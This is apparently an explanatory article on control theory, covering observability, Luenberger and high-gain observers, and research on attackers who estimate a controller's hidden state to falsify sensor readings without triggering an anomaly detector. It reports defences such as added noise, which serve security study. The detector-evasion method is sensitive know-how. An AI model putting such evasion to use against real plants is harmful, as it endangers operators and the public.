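# Estimating the hidden internal states of learned controllers from their inputs and outputs

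## What recovering a controller's hidden state means

State estimation means working out a system's internal condition from signals that can be measured from outside. Engineers mostly use it on physical systems. For example, if a cart has a sensor for its position but none for its speed, a computer can estimate the speed from the record of positions. The same mathematics applies when the system is itself a controller, which receives sensor readings and produces actions. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a neural network that moves a robot's legs. Many controllers have a memory, so the same reading can lead to different actions at different times, and a person who watches only the readings and actions does not see that memory. In control theory, algorithms called observers compute a running estimate of such hidden quantities from the visible signals.

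### Notation, and a controller with one stored number

Let s be the sensor reading that enters the controller, a the action that leaves it, and z its hidden state. Two equations describe the controller:

dz/dt = f(z, s),  a = g(z, s).

The function f gives the rate at which the memory changes, and g gives the action. The plant is the physical system or environment the controller acts on, and x is the plant's state. Actions change x, and x determines the next readings, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. Control textbooks usually describe how to estimate the plant's state, and write u for the plant's input and y for its output. Here the controller takes the plant's place, so its input s corresponds to u and its output a corresponds to y.

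The hidden state z is whatever one must know, besides the future readings, to predict the controller's future actions. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, also treat a system's state as its memory, the only variable through which the past affects the future.

The proportional-integral (PI) controller is about the simplest case with a memory, and a very common one. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of the controllers for more than 100 boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong Province, where 94.4% were of this type. A PI controller compares the reading with a target value r, the setpoint, and forms the error e = r − s. Its action is a multiple of the present error plus a multiple of the accumulated past error. With gains of 2 and 0.5 the equations are

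dz/dt = e,  a = 2e + 0.5z.

Suppose an outsider knows these equations and the setpoint, and sees an error of 1 and an action of 5. The present error accounts for 2 of the 5. The remaining 3 must equal 0.5z, so the stored integral is z = 6. The outsider can work this out from one reading and one action from the same moment, without any history.

Engineers do the same calculation in reverse when they switch a process from manual to automatic control. If the operator was applying 5 at an error of 1, the integrator has to start at 6 to avoid a sudden change in the plant's input. The software company MathWorks documents a controller block with a tracking mode, which adjusts the integrator's value so that the block's output follows another signal.

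### Seeing both signals, or only one

That calculation used both s and a. With only one of them the problem changes a good deal, even for this small controller.

An outsider who sees only s can run a copy of the known equations, starting from a guessed memory and feeding in the observed readings. Lecture notes from Purdue University call this an open-loop observer and describe it as impractical, because the error in the estimate shrinks only if the system's own dynamics shrink it, and the designer cannot speed that up. In the PI controller the error never shrinks, because the true memory and the copy both add up the same e, so a guess that is wrong by 6 stays wrong by 6. Someone who has watched since the controller was at z = 0 can avoid this error by starting the copy there. If the memory fades, the error fades too. Copies given the same input then converge, a property called contraction.

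An outsider who sees only a seems to be worse off. An action of 5 fits e = 1 and z = 6, but it also fits e = 2 and z = 2. Over time, however, the actions contain more than that. Solving the action equation for the error gives e = (a − 0.5z)/2, and putting this into dz/dt = e gives

dz/dt = 0.5a − 0.25z.

The equation no longer contains the unseen reading or the setpoint. Running it on the observed actions gives an estimate whose error shrinks as exp(−t/4), so an initial error of 6 falls to about 2.2 after four units of time and to 0.3 after twelve. The method resembles automatic reset, an early hardware form of integral control described by Åström and Murray. In automatic reset, a filter smooths the controller's output and feeds it back, and the filter's content is the integral term.

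So for this controller, the actions alone are more useful for estimating the hidden state than the readings alone. This result depends on the particular numbers. If the gain were −2 instead of 2, the sign in the last equation would flip and the error would grow instead of shrinking.

### What the outsider knows beforehand

All of this assumed the full equations, numbers included. Often an outsider has less.

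An outsider may know the form of the equations but not the constants, as in a = k₁e + k₂z with unknown gains. Lecture notes from Linköping University describe the standard method, which is to treat the unknown constants as extra states that never change and estimate them along with the real ones. The notes warn of many traps. In the PI case, the method works if the error varies enough. When e jumps from 1 to 2, z cannot jump with it, so an immediate rise of 2 in the action gives k₁ = 2. When e then holds at 2 for one unit of time, z grows by 2, so a rise of 1 in the action gives k₂ = 0.5. But a good controller keeps the error near zero, which makes its gains and state hard to recover, because at e = 0 the outsider sees only the product k₂z.

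Knowing only a controller's purpose, such as holding a room at 20 degrees, gives weaker clues. Åström and Murray prove that a controller with integral action has zero error in any steady state it reaches. They also point out that a purely proportional controller reaches zero error if someone adds the right constant to its output and there is no disturbance. So an outsider who sees the error return to zero after a lasting disturbance has some reason to suspect that the controller stores a quantity that grew to compensate. The outsider can't tell from the purpose how the controller stores that quantity, or on what scale.

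Without prior knowledge, the outsider can at best construct some state that predicts the actions. Suppose the controller stored ten times the accumulated error and used a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.5. Its memory would hold 60 instead of 6, but every action would be the same. The outsider cannot distinguish the two versions from any record of s and a, because they differ only by a change of coordinates, an invertible relabelling of the hidden state.

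### Observability and detectability

An outsider who has a controller's inputs, outputs and full equations may still be unable to recover its hidden state. Khalil and Praly (2013), in *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control*, describe the task as finding a state from which the known equations reproduce the recorded output over some window of time. If the model and the data are exact, the true state does this, but other states may too.

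Observability determines whether a controller's hidden state can be recovered from its inputs and outputs. A controller is observable if, for any two different hidden states, some input makes the outputs differ. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese call a state unobservable if, for every input, it produces the same output as the zero state.

For linear controllers there is a test. Let z contain n numbers, and let

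dz/dt = Az + Bs,  a = Cz + Ds,

where A, B, C and D are constant matrices. The outsider knows s, so its contribution to the action can be computed and, as lecture notes from Stanford University put it for the discrete-time version, subtracted out. What is left of the action equals Cz, its first derivative equals CAz, its second CA²z, and so on. Stacking these rows gives the observability matrix

O = [C; CA; CA²; … ; CAⁿ⁻¹].

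The stack can stop at n − 1 because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every higher power of A is a linear combination of the lower ones. If O has rank n, only one z fits the derivatives, and the controller is observable. If the rank is lower, adding any vector in the null space of O to z leaves the derivatives unchanged, so they determine z only up to such a vector.

A controller's actions do not always determine its hidden state. Suppose its memory has two cells that each lose their content at rate 1, and its action is the difference z₁ − z₂, so that A = −I and C = [1 −1]. The rows of O are [1 −1] and [−1 1], so the rank is 1 instead of 2. Adding 10 to both cells changes no action, now or later. But the extra 10 leaks away, so a running copy still ends up with the right values. This weaker property, detectability, means that any part of the state the signals do not reveal dies out. Glad (2014),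 in *Dynamic Systems 2014, Lecture 2*, states it as the requirement that all eigenvalues of the unobservable part have negative real parts. Eigenvalues are the numbers that determine how fast each natural mode of a linear system grows or decays. If the cells do not leak (A = 0), the rank is still 1, but the extra 10 stays and the controller is not detectable. If they leak at different rates, 1 and 2, the rows become [1 −1] and [−1 2], the rank is 2, and the actions determine both cells.

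Glad also gives a second form of the rank test, due to Popov, Belevitch and Hautus. The system is observable if and only if no nonzero vector p satisfies both Ap = λp and Cp = 0, which means that every natural mode affects the output. For the two equally leaky cells, p = (1, 1) and λ = −1 satisfy both equations, so the test gives both the invisible direction and its rate of decay.

Peet's *Observability* shows that a change of coordinates splits any linear system into an observable part and a remainder whose starting value does not affect the output. An outsider who only wants to predict actions can ignore the remainder, which is not hidden state under the definition above. Someone who wants to know everything the hardware stores will miss part of it, because no algorithm can recover the remainder's starting value from s and a.

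### The Luenberger observer

Running a copy makes no use of the actions. The observer that David Luenberger introduced in the 1960s runs the same copy and corrects it whenever its predicted action differs from the real one. With ẑ for the estimate and â = Cẑ + Ds for the predicted action, it is

dẑ/dt = Aẑ + Bs + L(a − â).

The matrix L is the observer gain, which the designer chooses. To see what the correction does, take the estimation error z̃ = z − ẑ and subtract the two state equations:

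dz̃/dt = (Az + Bs) − (Aẑ + Bs) − L(Cz + Ds − Cẑ − Ds) = (A − LC)z̃.

All terms in s cancel, so the error follows the same law whatever the plant does. Setting L = 0 gives back the running copy. In the PI example, with e as the input, A = 0 and C = 0.5, so the equation becomes dz̃/dt = −0.5L z̃. With L = 4, the error that stayed at 6 in the running copy falls to about 0.8 after one unit of time. Direct algebra was even faster in that example, but it worked because the action revealed the single stored number. In a larger controller, the action has fewer components than the memory, and the observer avoids the repeated differentiation of a noisy signal that direct algebra would require.

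Dahleh and colleagues state the theorem behind the method. A designer can place the eigenvalues of A − LC anywhere, as long as complex ones come in conjugate pairs, and so make the error decay as fast as desired, if and only if the system is observable. Unobservable modes remain in the error whatever L is, so an L that brings the whole error to zero exists if and only if the system is detectable.

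They are cautious about using large gains, even though the theorem allows them, because noise in the measured output enters the error equation multiplied by L. Large gains also make problems more likely when the model leaves something out. Their example is a pendulum balancing on a cart, with a sensor for the cart's position only. Placing all four eigenvalues at −4 requires gains as large as 5,524.7, so a position error of 0.001 adds about 5.5 to the rate of change of the estimated angular velocity. The Kalman filter is the same observer with L chosen to minimise the expected squared error under a statistical model of the noise. The high-gain observer for nonlinear systems instead deliberately uses a very large gain.

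### Nonlinear controllers

When f and g are nonlinear, there is no single matrix O, but Hermann and Krener found a close substitute. Their test uses the gradients, at one state z₀, of the output function g and of all the functions obtained by repeatedly differentiating g along the motions that f produces under constant inputs. If these gradients span all n dimensions, nearby states can be distinguished from z₀ without the system having to travel far. For a linear system, the gradients are the rows of O. The test is only local. In an example from Hermann and Krener, written here as dz/dt = s with a = (cos z, sin z), a controller adds up all its turning but acts only on its heading. It passes the test at every state, yet z and z + 2π lead to the same actions forever. Failing the test is not quite conclusive either. For a constant memory with a = z³, the gradient is zero at z = 0, but the cube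 root of a still gives z.

For a nonlinear controller, whether the hidden state can be recovered also depends on the input. *Rank Conditions for Observability and Controllability for Time-varying Nonlinear Systems* (2020) lists this as a difference from the linear case, along with the fact that observability is a local property. If a controller multiplies its reading s by a stored factor z to produce the output a = sz, then a reading of zero reveals nothing about z. An experimenter in a laboratory could supply a nonzero reading, but an outsider who can only watch has to rely on the readings the plant supplies, which may never be informative.

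### Two meanings of "internal", and what training changes

A controller's internal state is easy to confuse with internal dynamics, a technical term in nonlinear control. Internal dynamics refers to the part of a system's state that is not a function of the output and its first few derivatives, stopping before the first derivative that the input enters directly. For example, a plant might have position x₁, velocity x₂ and a third state x₃ that adds to the acceleration, as the action does. If the sensor measures position, then the output and its first derivative are position and velocity, so x₃ belongs to the internal dynamics, even though someone who knew the action and could measure the acceleration could find x₃ by subtraction. The controller's memory z, by contrast, is the controller's whole state, including any part that one can read directly from the action.

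A person chose the PI controller's equation dz/dt = e, and so defined z as accumulated error. A learned controller, such as a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its own earlier values back in as memory), instead comes from a training procedure that adjusts a large number of weights until performance improves. Anyone with the weights has f and g in full and can in principle apply everything above, but nobody assigned meanings to the individual coordinates of z, and they may have no tidy ones. An engineer who recovers z = 6 from the PI controller learns how much error has accumulated, but one who recovers two hundred numbers from a network must relate them to something outside the network before they answer any such question. Someone without the weights may know only what the network was for, and a network can score well on its training task by a method that its trainers did not have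 in mind.

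## A linear controller with known equations

An outsider who knows a linear controller's equations and sees both its readings and its actions can always recover its hidden state. *On the confidentiality of controller states under sensor attacks* (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2020) studies when the equations and readings are enough without the actions.

Umsonst and Sandberg consider an attacker who has broken into the network that carries sensor readings from a plant to its controller. The attacker knows the equations of both the plant and the controller, knows the statistics of the noise, and sees every reading, but can't see the controller's actions. Umsonst and Sandberg expect operators to protect the actions better because tampering with them has an immediate physical effect.

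Many plants have an anomaly detector, a program that compares each reading with a predicted one and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. To falsify readings without raising an alarm, the attacker has to keep them close to the predictions, which the controller computes from z. Earlier papers on such attacks mostly assumed that the attacker already had z. Umsonst and Sandberg ask whether the attacker can estimate z perfectly, meaning that the error is zero on average and its variance goes to zero over time.

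Time runs in steps k, as in a digital controller. The controller and the plant follow

z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bs(k),  a(k) = Cz(k) + Ds(k),

x(k+1) = Aₚx(k) + Bₚa(k) + w(k),  s(k) = Cₚx(k) + v(k),

where w is random disturbance in the plant and v is sensor noise. The first line has no random term. The closed loop is stable and has been running for a long time when the attacker arrives, so the attacker does not know where z started. The controller has no superfluous memory, which makes it observable.

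Umsonst and Sandberg remark that if the attacker also saw the actions, a standard observer built from the controller's equations, such as the Luenberger observer, would always work. Sensor noise does no harm, because the controller computes its next state from the same noisy reading that the attacker has. In discrete time, a designer can place all eigenvalues of the error equation at zero, which eliminates the error in at most n steps for a controller that stores n numbers.

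### A copy and its starting error

Without the actions, the attacker can still run a copy of the controller on the observed readings, ẑ(k+1) = Aẑ(k) + Bs(k). As in continuous time, the readings cancel out of the error z̃ = z − ẑ:

z̃(k+1) = Az̃(k), and so z̃(k) = Aᵏz̃(0).

Neither w nor v appears. A noisy reading moves the controller and the copy by the same amount, so they differ only because the starting value is unknown.

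Whether that difference shrinks, persists or grows depends on A. If a controller stores one number, z(k+1) = cz(k) + s(k), and a copy starts out wrong by 1, the copy's error after 20 steps is about 0.012 for c = 0.8, exactly 1 for c = 1, and about 6.7 for c = 1.1. With more than one stored number, the spectral radius ρ(A), the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of A, takes the place of c. A controller is stable if ρ(A) < 1. An integrator, like the one in the PI controller, has an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

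A controller with c = 1.1 can work in a closed loop, even though its memory would blow up on its own. Its actions move the plant, which changes the readings, and these counteract the growth in z. The copy receives the same readings, but they respond to the true z and not to ẑ, so nothing corrects the copy's error.

### What the attacker learns from the plant

The copy doesn't use the plant's equations, which the attacker also knows, and the plant reacts to the actions that the attacker cannot see. In the PI controller from the previous section, the action at zero error is 0.5z. If the plant model implies that holding the plant where it is takes an action of 3, then z must be near 6. It may not be exactly 6, because a disturbance may also be helping to hold the plant there.

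The best way to combine such evidence over time, for a linear system with Gaussian noise, is a Kalman filter that estimates the plant and the controller together. Since the attacker knows s(k), it can stay in the equations as a known input, and the joint state follows

[x(k+1); z(k+1)] = F[x(k); z(k)] + [BₚD; B]s(k) + [w(k); 0],  F = [Aₚ BₚC; 0 A].

The reading is s = H[x; z] + v with H = [Cₚ 0]. Let Q be the covariance of the joint disturbance [w; 0] and R that of v. The covariance Σ of the filter's error then follows a Riccati equation,

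Σ(k+1) = FΣFᵀ + Q − FΣHᵀ(HΣHᵀ + R)⁻¹HΣFᵀ,

with Σ(k) on the right-hand side. The first term carries the present uncertainty forward, the second adds the new disturbance, and the third removes what the latest reading has taught the attacker. A perfect estimate of z means that Σ(k) approaches

Σ∞ = [P 0; 0 0],

where P is the uncertainty about the plant that remains even for the operator's own Kalman filter, and the block for z is zero.

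Umsonst and Sandberg first show that Σ∞ is always a steady state of the Riccati equation, because no noise enters z and an attacker who once knows it exactly will continue to know it. Their main theorem is that the filter's covariance converges to Σ∞ from an uncertain start if and only if ρ(A) ≤ 1. At Σ∞ the filter uses measurements to correct only its estimate of x. It updates its estimate of z by running a copy of the controller, so any small error in that estimate evolves according to A. If ρ(A) > 1, the error grows and Σ∞ is unstable. The covariance then converges to a different steady state, where some uncertainty about z remains.

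A simplified calculation gives the same three cases. Suppose that everything the attacker learns from the plant amounts to one noisy measurement of z per step, with noise variance 1. (The real evidence arrives more indirectly, by way of the plant's dynamics.) For the controller with one stored number, the variance p of the attacker's error then follows

p(k+1) = c²p(k)/(p(k) + 1).

If p starts at 1 and c = 0.8, p falls to zero exponentially. For c = 1, p equals 1/(k+1) after k steps, which is about 0.05 after 20 steps and one millionth after a million. For c = 1.1, p levels off at c² − 1 = 0.21. In this last case the attacker still learns the starting error more and more precisely, but the controller multiplies the remaining uncertainty by 1.1 at every step, and in the long run the two effects cancel.

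### Integrators

When ρ(A) = 1, the answer depends on the kind of observer. Umsonst and Sandberg prove that the covariance converges exponentially fast if and only if ρ(A) < 1. For an integrator, the covariance still converges, but more slowly, at a rate of 1/(k+1) in the simplified calculation.

They also consider observers with a fixed gain, which always give new readings the same weight. Such an observer finds z perfectly if and only if ρ(A) < 1, its gain on the controller part is zero, and its gain on the plant part makes the plant error shrink to zero. With an integrator, a gain of zero never removes the starting error, and any other fixed gain keeps adding sensor noise to the estimate. The Kalman filter avoids both problems by starting with a positive gain and lowering it towards zero, much as a running average gives each new number less weight than the one before.

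If the controller is stable, the attacker therefore needs to know much less than the paper assumes. Umsonst and Sandberg point out that the attacker doesn't need the noise statistics. The attacker doesn't need a plant model either, because the gain on the controller part of the observer is zero, which makes that part just a copy of the controller.

### Three tanks and two heaters

Umsonst and Sandberg test the theory in a simulation of three connected tanks. Inputs act on the first and third tanks, sensors measure the second and third, and the controller takes a reading every half second. Its hidden state z consists of three numbers that are its running estimate of the tanks' state, so an attacker who recovers z learns that estimate. The controller computes its action by multiplying z by a gain matrix.

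They choose the gain matrix in three ways. All three make the closed loop stable, but the controller's own spectral radius is 0.4167 in the first version, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third. The attacker's error goes to zero quickly against the first version and stays noisy indefinitely against the second. The error against the third, with the time-varying Kalman filter, shrinks but is still not zero after a million steps, which is almost six days at two readings per second.

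A simulation gives the attacker a perfect model, which nobody has of a real plant. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021), by the same two authors, repeats the attack on a small teaching rig with two heaters and two temperature sensors, held near 40 °C and read once per second. The physics is nonlinear and the distribution of the noise is unknown. The first controller is stable, with a spectral radius of 0.9449, and the attacker runs a copy of it. After 300 seconds the largest error in the estimate is below 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, about what the theory predicts, since 0.9449³⁰⁰ is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸. The nonlinearity and noise don't affect this error because the attacker copies only the controller, which is a program that follows its equations exactly. The attacker then uses the estimate to raise one heater's temperature by 3.64 °C without triggering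 an alarm.

The second controller adds integral action, so its spectral radius is 1 and a copy of it no longer recovers its state. The attacker must instead use a time-varying Kalman filter with a linearised plant model and assumed noise covariances. The estimation error has not reached zero after 1,800 seconds and rises towards the end. When the attacker begins to falsify readings, the detector raises an alarm.

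Umsonst and Sandberg conclude that integral action can help protect a system. That seems right for this rig, but the experiment doesn't show why the filter failed. The assumed covariances were guesses, and a wrong model can stop a Kalman filter from converging. Or 1,800 steps may have been too few, because convergence is slow for an integrator even when the model is perfect, as in the tank simulation. Umsonst and Sandberg also found a drawback to integral action. They calculate that an attacker who obtained z another way could raise the temperature by 9.13 °C with the integrating controller, compared with 4.79 °C with the stable one.

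### Keeping the state private

The copy works because the controller adds no randomness of its own, and the defence that Umsonst and Sandberg propose is to add some. They describe it as uncertainty at the controller's input. In the equations it is a random term ν(k) in the state update:

z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bs(k) + ν(k).

The attacker may know the statistics of ν but not its values, so each step adds a new error to the copy. If ν has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the one-number controller with c = 0.8, the copy's error no longer shrinks to zero. Its standard deviation settles at 0.1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.17.

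The noise also reaches the actions and, through them, the plant. To limit this, the operator caps the total variance that the noise may add to the closed loop, then solves a convex optimisation problem to find the noise covariance that leaves the attacker most uncertain within the cap. In the tank simulation, Umsonst and Sandberg tried caps of 0.1 and 10. The larger cap made the attacker's error and the controller's state noisier but had little further effect on the tanks. On the heater rig, noise with a variance of 0.01 in each component of z was enough to stop the attacker's estimate from converging. The heater power became slightly noisier, and the temperatures hardly changed. When the attacker started to falsify readings, the detector's output crossed the alarm threshold almost immediately.

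This defence gives rather limited privacy. On the rig the attacker's estimate was still right on average, and in the scalar example it is off by about 0.17. Umsonst and Sandberg mention that an attacker may only be curious about what the control centre is doing, and a small error matters little for that purpose. The defence does work against attackers whose falsified readings have to match the controller's predictions closely.

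An unstable controller also keeps the attacker from a perfect estimate, without any added noise. Some plants can only be stabilised by an unstable controller, so they already have this protection. For other plants, Umsonst and Sandberg advise against using one. One reason is that it worsens the overall effect of feedback on disturbances. The sensitivity function gives the factor by which feedback amplifies or suppresses a disturbance at each frequency. If plant and controller are both stable, the logarithm of this factor averages to zero over all frequencies, so better suppression at some frequencies means amplification at others. Unstable eigenvalues make the average positive. In a discrete-time loop with one sensor, one actuator and a stable plant, a controller eigenvalue of 1.5 raises the average to ln 1.5, so feedback amplifies disturbances by a factor of 1.5 in the geometric mean. The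 other reason is that the controller's memory grows rapidly if the connection fails. Without readings to correct it, a memory with an eigenvalue of 1.5 grows more than three-thousandfold in 20 steps, which is ten seconds in the tank example.

### Seeing the actions instead of the readings

Breukelman and Sandberg (2025), in *Unknown Input Observers Breaking Confidentiality of Controller States*, consider the reverse case, in which the attacker sees the actions but not the readings. The condition then concerns the controller's zeros rather than its eigenvalues, which engineers also call its poles. A zero is a growth factor λ for which the hidden state and the readings can both be multiplied by λ at every step while the action stays at zero. If λ is larger than 1 in magnitude, the hidden state can grow without affecting the actions.

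In the one-number controller, let the action be a = z + ds. Solving for the unseen reading and substituting, as with the PI controller, gives

z(k+1) = (c − 1/d)z(k) + a(k)/d.

An attacker can run this equation on the actions, and each step multiplies the error by c − 1/d, the controller's zero. For c = 1.1 and d = 1, this factor is 0.1, so the attacker can estimate z from the actions within a few steps but never from the readings. For c = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the factor is −1.2, so the method based on actions fails, but the attacker can estimate z from the readings. The PI controller is like the first case, since its stored integral could be estimated from its actions but not from its readings.

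When the controller's present action does not depend on its present reading (D = 0), the attacker cannot solve for s in this way. Breukelman and Sandberg instead use an unknown-input observer, which updates its estimate from a short window of consecutive actions, weighted so that the effects of the unseen readings cancel. The estimate is delayed by up to the length of the window. The method also requires that the controller have at least as many actions as readings and that all its zeros be smaller than 1 in magnitude. Their poster *Confidentiality in Networked Control Systems* compares this observer with a Kalman filter. The filter requires the noise statistics and the equations of both the controller and the plant, while the observer requires only the controller's equations.

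### When the equations are only roughly right

Neither the unknown-input observer nor the copy of a stable controller needs a model of the plant, but both need the controller's equations. Umsonst and Sandberg leave open how well an attacker can estimate the controller's state with less knowledge of the model, and later theory has mostly addressed other questions. *Controller confidentiality for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (Chong, 2022) extends the problem to nonlinear loops, and *Confidentiality of Linear Control Systems with Quadratic Output Under Sensor Attacks* (Manaa, van de Wouw and Chong, 2026) treats a sensor that measures a quadratic function of the plant's state. In both papers, the attacker knows the plant and the controller completely.

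For the copy, the effect of a small mistake is easy to work out. If the true constant is c and the attacker uses ĉ, the error follows

z̃(k+1) = ĉz̃(k) + (c − ĉ)z(k),

so the true state keeps feeding new error into the estimate. When z holds steady, the error settles at (c − ĉ)/(1 − ĉ) times z. An attacker who uses 0.79 for a true 0.8 ends up wrong by about 5 per cent. An attacker who uses 0.99 for a true 1, and so takes an integrator for a memory with a slow leak, ends up wrong by 100 per cent: the controller holds its value and the copy drains to zero.

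## A two-state nonlinear controller and the high-gain observer

A running copy needs accurate equations. An outsider who also sees the actions can use a high-gain observer instead, which is a Luenberger observer with gains so large that it works even with a poor model of the controller. Its simplest use is on a controller with two states whose action is the first of them:

dz₁/dt = z₂,  dz₂/dt = f(z, s),  a = z₁.

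A motion controller that issues a smooth position command could have this form, with z₁ as the commanded position and z₂ as the commanded velocity. The possibly nonlinear function f computes an acceleration from the state and the sensor reading. The outsider sees the position command but not the velocity.

Differentiating the recorded actions directly is a bad way to estimate z₂, the rate of change of the action, because it amplifies high-frequency measurement noise. *Observer-based Differentiators for Noisy Signals* (2025) uses the test signal 5t + sin t + 1 + 0.04 cos 60t, in which the last term is noise. The true derivative, 5 + cos t, lies between 4 and 6. Differentiation multiplies the noise's amplitude by its frequency, 60, so an amplitude of 0.04 in the signal becomes 2.4 in the derivative.

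### The observer and its error

The high-gain observer for this controller is

dẑ₁/dt = ẑ₂ + (α₁/ε)(a − ẑ₁),

dẑ₂/dt = f̂(ẑ, s) + (α₂/ε²)(a − ẑ₁).

Here f̂ is the outsider's model of f, α₁ and α₂ are positive constants, and ε is a small positive number. Both gains grow without limit as ε approaches zero. An outsider with no model of f can set f̂ = 0.

Subtracting these equations from the controller's gives the error z̃ = z − ẑ:

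dz̃₁/dt = −(α₁/ε)z̃₁ + z̃₂,

dz̃₂/dt = −(α₂/ε²)z̃₁ + δ,  where δ = f(z, s) − f̂(ẑ, s).

δ is the outsider's total error about f. If δ is constant, the estimation errors settle where both right-hand sides are zero, at z̃₁ = ε²δ/α₂ and z̃₂ = εα₁δ/α₂. With α₁ = 3, α₂ = 2, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error in z₂ settles at 0.015 and the error in z₁ at 0.00005. In a running copy, the same δ would make z₂ wrong by 1 after one unit of time, and the error would keep growing.

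For a δ that varies, Khalil and Praly rescale the errors. With η₁ = z̃₁/ε and η₂ = z̃₂, the equations become

ε dη₁/dt = −α₁η₁ + η₂,

ε dη₂/dt = −α₂η₁ + εδ.

The ε on the left speeds up the error's own dynamics by a factor of 1/ε, and the ε in front of δ shrinks the effect of the inaccurate model. The rescaling works because the second gain grows as the square of the first. If only the second gain grew, the error would oscillate faster with no added damping.

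### Peaking

The division by ε in η₁ has a cost. A starting error of 1 in z₁ is a starting value of 1/ε in η₁, and part of it passes into η₂, which is the error in z₂. With α₁ = 3, α₂ = 2, an exact model (δ = 0) and no starting error in z₂, the solution is

z̃₂(t) = −(2/ε)(e^(−t/ε) − e^(−2t/ε)).

The size of this error rises to 1/(2ε) at time ε ln 2 and then decays. The peak is 5 for ε = 0.1 and 50 for ε = 0.01, even though z₂ itself may never exceed 1. This is called the peaking phenomenon. A smaller ε makes the peak higher and narrower, while the area under the curve stays at 1.

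An outsider who only watches can discard the first few estimates. With ε = 0.01, the error is below 0.01 by t = 0.1. In the two-state case, the outsider can also avoid the peak by starting ẑ₁ at the first recorded action, because z̃₂ then declines steadily from its starting value. In a controller with a third state, this is not enough, because an error in the starting value of ẑ₂ makes ẑ₃ peak.

The outsider has to be careful with the model f̂, because the observer feeds its own estimates into it. If the model contains z₂³ and ẑ₂ briefly reaches 50, the cubic term reaches 125,000. Khalil and Praly therefore recommend saturating the estimates (clipping them to the range the true state can occupy) before they enter the model.

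### Peaking in a feedback loop

Engineers mostly run high-gain observers inside feedback loops, where a peak can do real damage. There the observed system is the plant, so s is its output and a is its input. Khalil and Praly use a linear plant as an example:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = a,  s = x₁.

The system could be a cart that moves under a force a, with a sensor for its position. A controller that measured both the position x₁ and the velocity x₂ could bring the cart smoothly to rest with a = −2x₁ − 2x₂. Because only the position is measured, the controller instead uses estimates of both states from an observer with gains 3/ε and 2/ε². The cart starts at position 1 with zero velocity, and both estimates start at zero.

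The loop is stable for every positive ε. Its eigenvalues are −1 ± i, the same as under full measurement, and the observer's own, −1/ε and −2/ε. In simulations, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the observer faster but does not bring the cart's motion closer to the motion under full measurement. At ε = 0.01 the action briefly reaches about −100. A smaller ε shortens the spike in the estimated velocity but leaves its area at 1. The controller multiplies the estimate by −2, so the spike changes the cart's velocity by about −2 however short it is. Under full measurement the velocity never goes below about −0.64.

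Khalil and Praly then repeat the simulation with the action limited to ±4, which is more than the controller needs anywhere in the region where the cart moves. With this limit, the trajectories approach those under full measurement as ε decreases. At ε = 0.01, the peak holds the action at its limit for about 0.05 units of time, which can change the velocity by at most 0.2. A smaller ε shortens that time further.

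A bystander needs none of this. Its estimate does not affect the system, so ignoring the estimate during the peak is enough.

### Noise

Suppose the outsider records z₁ + v instead of z₁, where the noise v never exceeds μ in size. The observer multiplies v by α₁/ε in one equation and by α₂/ε² in the other. Khalil and Praly show that once the peak is over, the error satisfies

‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ c₁ε + c₂μ/ε,

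where c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on ε. The first term comes from δ and the second from the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best choice, ε = √(c₂μ/c₁), at which the bound equals 2√(c₁c₂μ).

With c₁ = c₂ = 1 and μ = 0.0001, the bound is smallest at ε = 0.01, where it equals 0.02. It rises to about 0.101 at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. Using a sensor with a hundredth of the noise reduces the best bound only by a factor of ten.

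No other method could avoid this square-root error without a model of f. Suppose the outsider knows only that the action's second derivative stays within ±1, and the recorded action is always zero. The true action could be zero, or it could be 0.0001 sin 100t with noise that cancels it, since this signal's second derivative stays within ±1 and its amplitude is no larger than μ. Its first derivative ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, so any estimate of z₂ could be wrong by at least 0.01.

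The bound covers the worst possible noise, and real noise may do less harm. Vasiljevic (2007), in *Differentiation with High-Gain Observers in the Presence of Measurement Noise*, gives an error bound that depends on the size of the noise but not on its frequency. Astolfi, Marconi and colleagues (2016) keep the gain fixed and show that the frequency matters a good deal, because the observer acts as a low-pass filter on fast noise. For f̂ = 0 one can see this from the transfer function, which gives the observer's response at each frequency. With p for the Laplace variable, the transfer function from the recorded action to ẑ₂ is

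α₂p/((εp)² + α₁εp + α₂).

At low frequencies this is close to p, which is exact differentiation, and at high frequencies it falls off. With α₁ = 3, α₂ = 2 and ε = 0.01, noise of amplitude 0.0001 causes an error of 0.0067 at the worst frequency, about 141 radians per unit of time, but only 0.0002 at 10,000. A constant offset in the recording has no effect on ẑ₂.

*Observer-based Differentiators for Noisy Signals* uses α₁ = 6 and α₂ = 8. For the 2025 test signal, with these values and ε = 0.1, the transfer function gives a noise error of about 0.42 in the derivative, compared with 2.4 from direct differentiation. The trade-off is that the estimate of the slowly varying part lags slightly and is wrong by up to about 0.07.

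A better model of f makes c₁ smaller, so the outsider can choose a larger ε and amplify the noise less. Observers that learn their equations from data involve a similar choice of gain.

### More hidden states

Suppose the controller has m states in a chain, so that they are the action and its first m − 1 derivatives. The observer then has gains α₁/ε, α₂/ε², and so on up to αₘ/εᵐ. In the general bound of Khalil and Praly, the noise error in the jth state grows as μ/ε^(j−1), and so does the height of the peak. For the last state in the chain, the bound is

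c₁ε + c₂μ/ε^(m−1).

Setting both constants to 1 and the noise to 0.0001 again, the best achievable bounds are as follows.

| States in the chain | Best ε | Bound for the last state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

If an outsider kept ε = 0.01 for a chain of four states, the noise term would be 100. *Output Feedback Controllers Based on a Bank of High-Gain Observers* (2019) derives a bound of the same form and solves it for the amount of noise that a given error bound allows. For small ε, the tolerable noise shrinks in proportion to ε^(m−1).

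Large gains also require fast sampling and many digits of precision. Khalil and Praly expect better hardware to reduce this problem over time, and they consider measurement noise the main remaining difficulty.

### From derivatives to states

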